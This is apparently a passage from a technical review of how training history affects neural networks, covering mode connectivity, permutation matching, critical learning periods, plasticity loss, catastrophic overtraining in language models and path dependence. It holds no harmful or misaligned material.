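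"Essentially no barriers" is a fair description if you compare these figures with the loss of an untrained network, which is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. But it understates how far the loss rises from the ends of the path. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the highest loss on the path is seven times the loss at the ends, and the network's loss had already fallen below that peak about halfway through training. The search can miss the lowest path, so these numbers are upper limits on the true barriers.

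Draxler and colleagues attribute the paths to spare capacity, using the same argument that an extra unit lets two others trade places. They also cite earlier work on a network with three hidden units, where high barriers disappeared once the hidden layer had more units. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found that the connections form regions with several dimensions, not just thin curves, and that each region joins many independently trained networks.

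This property, called mode connectivity, means that solutions from different runs mostly lie in one connected region of low loss rather than in separate pits. But the paths join solutions of about the same quality, so we can't tell from them whether a much better one exists elsewhere.

### Copying a network partway through training

If almost any two trained networks are connected by some curved path, the existence of a path can't tell us much about how two runs differ. Straight lines are a stricter test. The error barrier between networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

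L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)

The last two terms subtract the weighted average of the two networks' losses, so a steady rise in loss from the better network to the worse one doesn't count as a barrier. If the barrier is about zero, the two networks are in the same basin.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* used this measure to find out when a run commits to a basin. The experiment has three steps:

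1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and finish training each one with a different random data order and different random distortions of the images.
3. Measure the barrier between the finished copies.

The barrier was measured in classification error, and a rise of less than two percentage points counted as no barrier. When the copies separated at the start of training, the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small one trained on MNIST. The barrier was smaller when the copies separated later, and it disappeared when they separated late enough.

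| Network | Dataset | Point from which copies share a basin | Share of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 of 63,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 of 63,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 of 171 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 of 90 | 20% |

An epoch is one pass over the data. These figures are for test error. On the training images, the barriers for the two ImageNet networks lasted longer, and for Inception-v3 they never fully disappeared in the range tested.

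Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same trend. To check this, Frankle's team trained each copy of the two CIFAR-10 networks for the full length, with the learning rate schedule restarted. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so the trend depends on the state of the network at the time of copying.

The same test largely explains why some lottery tickets fail to match the full network. Heavily pruned subnetworks reached the full network's accuracy only if copies of the same subnetwork ended up in one basin. At the standard learning rate, a ResNet-20 ticket reset to its initial weights failed the test, and its accuracy was 3.2 percentage points below the full network's. Tickets trained at a lower rate or rewound to an early checkpoint passed.

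Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured what else changes around this time. They trained ResNet-20 networks for 200 epochs, and copies made after two or three epochs (1 to 1.5% of training) already ended in the same basin. The neural tangent kernel, which theorists treat as fixed in extremely wide networks, changed fastest during those few epochs and then kept changing at a slow, steady rate.

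To find out how much the network had learned by a given epoch, Fort and colleagues replaced it at that point with its linear approximation and trained the approximation instead. Starting the approximation after three or four epochs rather than at the beginning cut the final error to a third or less. The approximation matched ordinary training only when it started after 30 to 90 epochs. Training therefore determines the basin long before the network finishes learning its features. Copies within one basin can still make different predictions on some images.

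### Why such small differences matter

Reordering the data can change the outcome because gradient steps don't commute, as Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) note in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of how the history of training affects its result. Suppose batches A and B have gradients g_A and g_B and Hessians H_A and H_B at the current weights. After a step on A with step size η, the gradient on B has changed by about −ηH_B g_A. The two possible orders therefore lead to weights that differ by about

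η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

This difference is usually tiny because the step size is squared. Optimizers that average past gradients also carry some history from step to step, but with a typical decay factor of 0.9, a gradient's weight in the average halves about every seven steps. Either effect can decide the final basin only if training amplifies it.

A saddle point can make the result of training depend on a small change made early on. With the loss (1 − vw)² and the starting point (0.0005, 0.0005), training ends at (1, 1). If v starts 0.0015 lower, at −0.001, training ends at (−1, −1), and a loss barrier of 1 separates the two endpoints. Subtracting 0.0015 from v 50 steps later, when both weights are close to 1, has no lasting effect.

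Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked for this kind of sensitivity in real networks. They copied a ResNet-20 during training, changed the weights of one copy slightly, and trained both on the same sequence of batches and image distortions, so that the change was the only difference. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier. By 0.5% of the way through, small changes had much less effect. By the halfway point, a change had to be about 10% as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier.

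Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start made training more stable, as did larger batches and a wider, shallower network. But even with a wide, shallow network and a long warm-up, copies whose initial weights differed slightly ended in different basins. Neither the distance nor the barrier between the copies showed the exponential growth during training that escape from a single saddle would suggest. Kwok and colleagues leave open what drives the divergence.

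### Matching up the units

Some barriers could be an artifact of how a network's units are ordered. For example, a two-unit network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and swapping its units gives a second network that computes the same function. Halfway between the two, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, this gives a barrier of ⅔. Swapping the units of one network back removes the barrier.

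Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that nearly all barriers between independently trained networks are of this kind. Reordering one network's units in the right way would then probably remove the barrier. They could not confirm this directly because there are far too many possible orders to try.

Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa made the search practical in 2022 with *Git Re-Basin*. One of their methods runs both networks on the same data and measures how strongly each unit in one network correlates with each unit in the same layer of the other. It then pairs the units one to one to maximize the total correlation. This is an assignment problem, which known algorithms solve exactly without trying every possible pairing.

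Another method pairs units with similar weights, so it needs no data. It is harder, because reordering one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next. The algorithm therefore goes through the layers one at a time, finds the best order for each given its neighbors, and repeats until nothing changes. The result may not be the best order for the whole network.

With this matching, Ainsworth's team joined residual networks trained independently on CIFAR-10 by straight lines with no barrier. But they needed a ResNet-20 with layers 32 times as wide as usual, and at the normal width a barrier remained. Matching also failed on networks that had only just begun to train, so training must make networks more alike, apart from the order of their units. The team also built a small example in which two networks solve a task perfectly, yet no reordering removes the barrier between them.

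A barrier that remains after matching is hard to interpret, because a better order might exist. Averaging also contributes to the barrier by reducing the variance of the units. If two matched units have a correlation of 0.5, their average has only three quarters of the variance of either one, and the signal gets weaker from layer to layer. In 2022, Keller Jordan and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the units of the averaged network, which reduced the barrier for ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 74%. Rescaling is useful for combining networks, but the rescaled networks no longer lie on the straight line between the original two.

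Kwok and colleagues tried weight matching on their slightly perturbed copies, and it did not lower the barriers. They take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions and not just swapped units. Hidden representations also differed more between copies with higher barriers, which supports their interpretation. However, they ran this test on a ResNet-20, an architecture that had to be extremely wide for matching to work. The conjecture is therefore well supported for very wide image networks but unproven for networks of ordinary width.

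### Barriers in transformers

Transformers have other symmetries besides the order of their units, so matching units alone removes less of the difference between two networks. In 2024 Neha Verma and Maha Elbayad matched both the units and the attention heads of separately trained BERT models, which are transformers for text. This lowered the barriers between the models but did not remove them.

Alexander Theus and colleagues went further in 2025 by also allowing rotations and other invertible transformations. The layers of a transformer all read from and add to a shared vector. If the normalization between layers only rescales this vector's length, you can rotate the vector and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it without changing the output. After aligning these symmetries too, they found straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers,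 and between independently trained GPT-2 models. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest language models.

Most users of language models start with a pretrained network and fine-tune it, or train it further on a narrower task. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same network share a starting point that is far from random. In vision models this usually keeps the runs in one basin, but Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuned language models can end up in different basins.

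Kwok and colleagues examined this with BERT checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. As in vision models, earlier and larger changes during fine-tuning led to higher barriers. More pretraining did not always lower the barriers. On two tasks that involve judging whether one text supports or answers another, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with over a billion parameters, on math word problems. They suspect that very long pretraining can make a model brittle, but they did not test this.

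### Damage from early blurring

Copies separated by these barriers usually have similar accuracy, so it mostly doesn't matter which basin a copy ends up in. But early training can also affect a network's quality if the data change.

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) based their experiment on a finding from biology that kittens with one eye covered early in life can have permanently poor vision in that eye. To imitate this, they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After some number of epochs, they switched to the sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs, as long as they trained another network on sharp images alone.

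If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error could be up to three times as high. In another version of the experiment, the blur lasted only 40 epochs and started at different times. It did the most harm around epoch 30 and little or none when it came late.

By contrast, networks that first trained on upside-down images or with swapped labels soon caught up. Replacing the images with noise did some lasting damage, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues reason that blurring does more damage because the network learns from it that images have no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about images from noise.

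The effect persisted at a constant learning rate, so its timing did not depend on lowering the rate. It also appeared with Adam, in a residual network, and in a fully connected network trained on MNIST. The effect was stronger in deeper networks.

To explain the effect, Achille and colleagues measured the Fisher information of the weights, which reflects how strongly a small change in them alters the network's output probabilities. Fisher information rose quickly at first and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving, and blur did the most harm when Fisher information was high. The middle layers had the most in networks trained on sharp images, while in networks trained on blurred images it was concentrated in the top layer. If the blur ended early, the middle layers came to have the most, but if it ended late, the distribution didn't change. These results fit the idea that the network loses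 its ability to reorganize, but they are correlations and don't prove that this loss causes the damage.

Critical learning periods can occur without bad local minima. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports them in networks whose squared loss has no spurious minima. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that the earlier work showed these periods come early in training but gave no systematic way to tell at which epoch they occur.

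The sensitive period is much longer than the two or three epochs in which Fort's networks settled on a basin, although both groups used CIFAR-10. The two groups used different networks and also tested different things. The branching experiment only reshuffles and distorts the same images, so copies that share a basin show that the outcome no longer depends on this kind of noise. A change in what the images contain can still alter where training ends up.

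### Starting from random labels

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) chose the network's starting point to do as much harm as possible. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorized these labels, then used plain SGD to train it on the original images with the correct labels.

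A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 classified every training image correctly, like one trained from random weights, but its test accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 84.8% for the other network. On CIFAR-100 the gap reached 40 percentage points for some networks. "Bad" here refers to test accuracy, not to training error as in "bad local minimum". These networks fit the training data about as well as possible, so the problem can't be detected from their training error.

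Plain SGD moved the weights only as far as it needed to fit the correct labels. Starting from random weights, the ResNet-18 moved a distance of 0.95 times the length of its final weight vector. Starting from the memorizing weights, it moved only 0.21 times that length.

In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) show how close a network can stay to its initial weights. Before training, they set some of the weights between two layers of 512 units to zero so that the rest formed the letter "a". After 1,000 epochs of training on handwritten symbols, the letter was still clearly visible, and the final loss was no worse than without it. They suggest that SGD can only find good minima near its starting point.

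Liu and colleagues' other runs show that this doesn't hold for training in general. They repeated the second stage with data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images), weight decay and momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step. With all three, the ResNet-18 moved 12.4 times the length of its final weights away from the memorizing solution. Part of that figure comes from weight decay, which shrinks the final weights themselves. They also tested the methods separately:

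| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy from memorizing weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that regularization steers training away from complicated solutions by penalizing them from the start, rather than only selecting among solutions that fit the data equally well. With augmentation, for instance, a network has to classify shifted and mirrored versions of each image correctly, and a network that has memorized individual images can't do that without changing a lot.

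Momentum fits this explanation less well, because it closed almost the entire gap on its own without penalizing complicated solutions. With the momentum setting used in these experiments, repeated gradients in the same direction add up to a step about ten times as large as plain SGD would take, so larger steps may be enough to move the weights out of the bad region. Liu and colleagues kept to standard learning rate schedules and note that an unusually high rate for a few iterations might also let plain SGD escape.

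## From 2019: why trained networks become harder to teach

Memorizing random labels is an artificial way to give a network a bad start. From 2019 on, researchers found that ordinary training on correct labels can also do lasting harm. This matters because new data keep arriving, and continuing from the existing weights (warm-starting) would take much less computation than starting again from random ones.

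### Half the data first

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, randomly split a set of training images in half. They trained a network to convergence on one half, then continued training it on both halves together. For comparison, they trained another network on both halves from random weights. The table shows accuracy on held-out images for networks trained with Adam. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Logistic regression has no hidden layer, and its loss has no spurious minima.

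| Model and dataset | Random start | Warm start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, SVHN | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the warm-started ResNet generalized less well than the randomly initialized one, although both fit the training images equally well. The warm-started network was therefore not stuck at a bad local minimum of the training loss. The two halves of the training data came from the same source, unlike the blurred and sharp images in the work on critical learning periods. Even a few epochs on the first half worsened generalization. When Ash and Adams added 1,000 images at a time and continued training after each addition, the generalization gap between the two networks widened as the dataset grew.

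They then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks did as well as those trained from random weights, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little in common with their starting weights.

Ash and Adams point to an imbalance in the gradients. A network that already fits the first half gets small gradients from those images and much larger ones from the new images, so the second round differs from normal training on the whole dataset. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, resets every weight before each new round:

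new starting weight = λ × old weight + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, shrinking multiplies every class's score by λᴸ. The highest score remains the highest, so the network gives the same answers with less confidence. Suppose a three-layer network has two classes, λ is 0.6, and the correct class leads by 10. Shrinking cuts the lead to 10 × 0.6³ = 2.16. The network is still right, but its loss on this example rises from 0.00005 to 0.11, so the example produces a sizable gradient again.

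When images arrived 1,000 at a time, shrinking with λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as restarting from random weights, and training was much faster. Some smaller values of λ gave even higher accuracy, but training took longer. Neither adding a lot of noise without shrinking nor shrinking only the last layer fully closed the accuracy gap. Weight decay helped, but networks started from random weights still did better with the same weight decay. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) later tested the method on fixed datasets, keeping 40% of each trained weight and adding 10% of a new random one in every network.

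### Thousands of tasks in a row

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, went from two rounds of training to thousands. In one experiment, a convolutional network learned to distinguish two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses, then another two, and so on. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and was tested on 200 others. The later tasks were no harder than the early ones. Accuracy on the early tasks reached 88%, but by the 2,000th task it had fallen close to or below that of a linear network at every step size shown. This decline in the ability to learn from new data is called loss of plasticity.

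In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and added five more every 200 epochs. After each addition, they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, the network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

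Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks after learning new ones. The ResNet-18 continued to train on all the old classes, so forgetting can't explain its lower accuracy. Loss of plasticity is also different from being in a local minimum. The loss changes with the task, so weights at a minimum for cats and houses are usually not even at a critical point for the next pair. A network may learn the new task badly because its gradients are small, because it needs very small steps, or because it ends up in a bad minimum of the new loss. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training doesn't show which of these is the cause.

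### Eight languages and a ninth

Language models also lose plasticity, at least small ones. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens in each of eight languages, one language after another, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's loss on new Vietnamese text fell. They then discarded the copy.

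At first, practice with other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. Later this reversed at every size. The 5- and 12-million-parameter models got worse right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The changes were small, however: the largest model's score improved by only a little over 1.5% before it began to decline. With P parameters, the decline starts after about

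1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. A model with ten times as many parameters can therefore train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before it starts to lose plasticity, so larger size postpones the problem without removing it.

Models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so abrupt changes of language are not the only cause. After 475 billion tokens of the mixture, Vietnamese became harder for the 27-million-parameter model to learn than it had been at the first measurement. When the languages came one at a time, this happened after 320 billion tokens.

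### Four proposed causes

Inactive units may be one cause. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input gets no gradient, so gradient descent can't reactivate it unless earlier layers change its inputs. In Dohare and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, the number of units active less than 1% of the time rose quickly. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted units whose activity was at most 1% of their layer's average. In the 53-million-parameter model, such units made up more than 95% of one layer. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, and its learning kept getting worse even though its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

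Large weights can also slow learning. In a layer that rescales its output to a standard size, doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged and halves the gradient. A plain gradient step is then half as large while the weights are twice as large, so it changes their direction only a quarter as much. Dohare and colleagues saw the weights grow steadily in a reinforcement-learning experiment where performance collapsed. In the language models, weight size was a poor predictor of plasticity. The 106-million-parameter model was losing plasticity between the 8th and 20th cycles while its weights shrank. The 53-million-parameter model became better at learning Vietnamese over its first seven cycles while its weights grew.

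A third explanation is that the units become too similar. Dohare and colleagues measured this by splitting a layer's activations into independent components and counting how many of the strongest it takes to exceed 99% of the total strength. They call this count the stable rank. Three components with strengths 10, 10 and 10 have a stable rank of 3, while strengths of 100, 0.3 and 0.2 have a stable rank of 1. A layer with a low rank gives later layers few distinct features. Rank fell as networks lost plasticity and remained high in networks that kept it. Gradient descent doesn't easily reverse this, because identical units receive identical gradients. However, *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in a model with 0.6 billion parameters during further training, so falling rank is not a general sign of trouble in language models.

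The fourth candidate is a change in the curvature of the loss. In 2023 Clare Lyle and colleagues linked loss of plasticity to such changes and found that it often occurs without inactive units. Very high curvature in a few directions makes the loss poorly conditioned, which slows progress in all the others. In the same year Alex Lewandowski and colleagues proposed that networks lose plasticity because fewer directions have noticeable curvature. Both could happen in one network, with a few directions growing sharper while the rest flatten.

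Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for attention heads that had become too diffuse or too concentrated, and again found no consistent relation to plasticity. They write that they have not found a "smoking gun". The four changes may well interact, and although they accompany plasticity loss, they don't necessarily cause it.

### Recycling units and restraining weights

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces units that contribute little. It scores each unit by a running average of

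size of the unit's output × sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

Occasionally, the unit with the lowest score gets new random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights are set to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the output until training changes them. Its score also starts at zero, so it is protected from replacement for a set number of steps. In the 512-unit last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, this method replaced about one unit every 200 steps. It eliminated the loss of plasticity, and the network ended with an accuracy of 76.1% on the 100 classes. Shrink and perturb, applied in small amounts at every step, reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate it.

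Dohare and colleagues conclude from these results that gradient descent needs a continual source of randomness to keep learning. Their ImageNet experiment casts some doubt on this, because accuracy kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks with ordinary weight decay, which adds no randomness. Continual backpropagation did better, however, and in the reinforcement-learning experiment weight decay made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behavior.

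Another option is to pull the weights toward their initial random values, which limits their growth without pushing them all toward zero. Saurabh Kumar and colleagues found in 2023 that this helps on several simple task sequences.

The evidence on normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, is mixed. Lyle and colleagues found that normalizing within each layer helped preserve plasticity. In Dohare and colleagues' tests, normalization made the loss of plasticity worse, as did Adam and dropout. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' language models lost plasticity even though they had normalization in every layer.

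### Agents that trust their first experiences

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and its behavior determines what data it sees next. Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues reported in 2022 that such agents often rely too heavily on their earliest experiences, a tendency they called the primacy bias. In one test, they let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot take 100 steps, then updated its network 100,000 times on those steps alone. Normal training afterward could not bring the agent up to the usual performance.

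Nikishin and colleagues found that a struggling agent's problem was in its network. They gave the agent's experiences to a new agent with random weights, which learned quickly from them. This showed that the data were good enough, which had been in doubt because an agent that behaves poorly may never see anything useful.

They therefore reset part or all of the network at regular intervals but kept the agent's stored experiences. Performance dropped after each reset but soon recovered, often to a higher level than before. The method works because the agent can relearn from those experiences. A language model whose pretraining took months can't recover so quickly.

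Dohare and colleagues found that performance could collapse even when the agent's environment never changed. Their simulated ant improved at walking over about the first 3 million training steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. An agent's data can change even in a constant environment because the data depends on the agent's behavior.

### Ossification

Pretraining is a warm start on a very large scale, so it could also make later learning harder. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared transformers trained on Python code, some starting from random weights and others pretrained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text.

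Pretraining helped most when there was little code to learn from. A pretrained model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, did as well as an untrained model would have done with about 1,000 times as much. While data are scarce, this multiplier falls by a factor of about 6.6 each time the amount of code increases tenfold.

Pretraining hurt the smallest models, with 1 million parameters, once they were fine-tuned on more than about 100 million characters of code. A model trained from scratch almost stops improving after a certain amount of code, and small pretrained models could not catch up to it even with 10 or 100 times that amount. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the weights seem to harden during pretraining and no longer adapt fully. They had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, and they cautioned that better settings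 might remove the effect and that large models might behave differently.

Ash and Adams had seen a similar crossover in image networks pretrained on a different dataset. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) reports one for a model of molecules, which did worse than a model without pretraining when the fine-tuning set was large. However, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) found that more pretraining kept lowering the loss after fine-tuning on every dataset it tested except the house cat genome. Ossification therefore seems to be a problem mainly for small models with plenty of new data, whereas fine-tuning usually involves large models and little data.

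### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, reported harm from longer pretraining in a more realistic setting. They fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of the billion-parameter OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a test of science questions. It did no better than a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

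The checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text they had seen. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each model. The longer a model had trained, the more its loss rose. After enough pretraining, this growing sensitivity outweighed the model's improvement from further training. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect as noise.

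Equally good networks can differ in how sensitive they are to changes in their weights. For example, the loss (1 − vw)² is zero at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but adding 0.1 to each weight raises it to 0.04 from the first point and to 1.04 from the second. The highest curvature is 50 times as high at the second point, and under the approximation behind Le Cun's saliency, a short move away from a minimum raises the loss in proportion to the curvature in that direction.

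Springer and colleagues also proved that sensitivity grows in a simple case, a linear network with two layers of width d that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s². If noise with standard deviation γ is then added to the weights, the feature also raises the loss by about 2dγ²s. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and raises it by 1, so learning it helps. A feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 and raises it by 0.15, so the noisy network would have a lower loss without it. Longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, and eventually each new one raises the noisy network's loss more than it lowers it.

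### Is it less learning or more forgetting?

In practice, developers choose the learning rate that works best for fine-tuning. When Springer and colleagues did this for a model with 30 million parameters, long pretraining still harmed what the model already knew, measured by its loss on general text, after fine-tuning on four of six tasks. It worsened results on the new task itself in only two of the six.

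Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, even describe overtrained models as more plastic, because they change more readily and lose old abilities as they do. They attribute this to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. A gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to a minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the weights leave the region if its curvature λ is greater than 2/η. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights out of sharp regions, and dividing the rate by ten lets them settle in regions up to ten times as sharp. They caution that no one has conclusively shown this for language models, which train with noisy gradients and usually with Adam.

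The small models in Springer's experiment all finished at a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with longer training. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat overtraining as a form of plasticity loss and compare it with their own formula. The formula predicts that decline begins at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both predictions fit Springer's results. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because the formula comes from models at most a third as large, and it describes how fast a model learns a new language rather than how much it forgets. Their models trained at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, so a falling rate can't have caused the decline they saw.

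### Pretraining for a flatter minimum

If sharp curvature makes fine-tuning destructive, pretraining that ends in a flatter region should help. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 20 to 150 million parameters. They confirmed that models become more sensitive with more pretraining tokens, and compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimization. This method takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights, which favors weights whose neighbors also have a low loss.

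When a 60-million-parameter model trained in the ordinary way on 192 billion tokens learned to write code, its loss on its pretraining text rose by 0.5. With the sharpness-aware method, the loss rose by only 0.1 for the same result on code. The difference remained when the models had the same loss before fine-tuning, so slower pretraining doesn't fully explain it.

The method roughly doubles the computation needed for training, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only near the end of training. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and used the method to train it on another 50 billion. The resulting model forgot 31% less than one trained with the standard recipe when it was later trained on math problems. It also lost 40% less performance when they compressed its weights to 4 bits each.

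Adjusting the learning-rate schedule can lead to a flatter region with less computation. In the same study, higher peak rates led to less forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model slightly worse. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best pretrained model, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave the best trade-off after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues against lowering the rate at all, and includes tests on 1-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) shows a similar trade-off for stronger weight decay, which makes models more adaptable but raises their pretraining loss.

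Developers who start from a finished model can still limit how much fine-tuning changes its weights. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each and found that lower learning rates preserved more of the old abilities at the same loss on the new data. Developers can also add a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values, and some versions penalize changes to the most important weights more heavily. In Springer and colleagues' linear model, such a penalty delays the harm from overtraining but makes the network worse at the new task. Watts and colleagues got better results with this kind of penalty after sharpness-aware pretraining than after ordinary pretraining.

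## From 2022: networks with the same score and different insides

Networks that trained on blurred images first, or that pretrained for too long, did worse on tests than comparable networks. Other effects of training history may not show up in a test score, because two networks can have the same accuracy while following different rules. The difference matters only on inputs unlike the training data. In 2022 two AI safety researchers, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, asked how often small changes in training produce such differences.

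### High and low path dependence

The post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes two extremes. With high path dependence, the mechanisms a network happens to learn early remain until the end of training, and they vary from run to run. With low path dependence, every run ends with much the same mechanisms, and new ones often replace old ones late in training.

Suppose a network can learn feature C or feature D but not both, and which one it learns depends on whether it first learned feature A, which leads to C, or feature B, which leads to D. A small change early in training then determines whether it learns C or D. But if a more powerful feature E later replaces whichever one it learned, all runs end up alike even though they differed halfway through.

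Hebbar and Hubinger list possible causes of high and low path dependence. It would be high if a task can be organized in several distinct and stable ways, if early features remove the gradient that would have built later ones, or if some mechanisms are hard to build gradually because they need a long series of steps that are useless individually. It would be low if sudden transitions like grokking wipe out early mechanisms, or if the task strongly favors one way of organizing it. The low-loss paths between very different solutions could also lower path dependence, since training might move along them.

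High and low path dependence each have advantages for safety. Suppose developers can check whether a half-trained model answers questions honestly, but the finished model is too complex to examine. The check is useful only if its result still holds at the end of training, as it would with high path dependence. Corrections made halfway through would also be more likely to last. But a second laboratory that copied a safe training procedure with small differences might get an unsafe model. With low path dependence, the two laboratories would get similar models, but a reassuring result halfway through training could be wrong by the end.

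This framework assumes that models that are consistent over time are inconsistent between runs, and vice versa. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether that is true and are mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to reality. Readers of the post disagreed. One would have bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures. Another trained a network with layers of 500 units on toy data and penalized large weights for only about the first 100 steps. The penalty changed how the network divided up the inputs, and the change was still there 5,000 steps later. A third doubted that one answer could cover all kinds of training and suggested choosing a procedure with the amount of path dependence you want.

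### Same test score, different rules

Fine-tuned language models with similar test scores can behave very differently on other examples. Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen had already fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs like "The judge thanked the baker" and "The baker thanked the judge", where the second sentence has the same words as the first but does not follow from it.

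Very few training examples penalize a model that only compares words, because sentences that share most of their words usually follow from each other.

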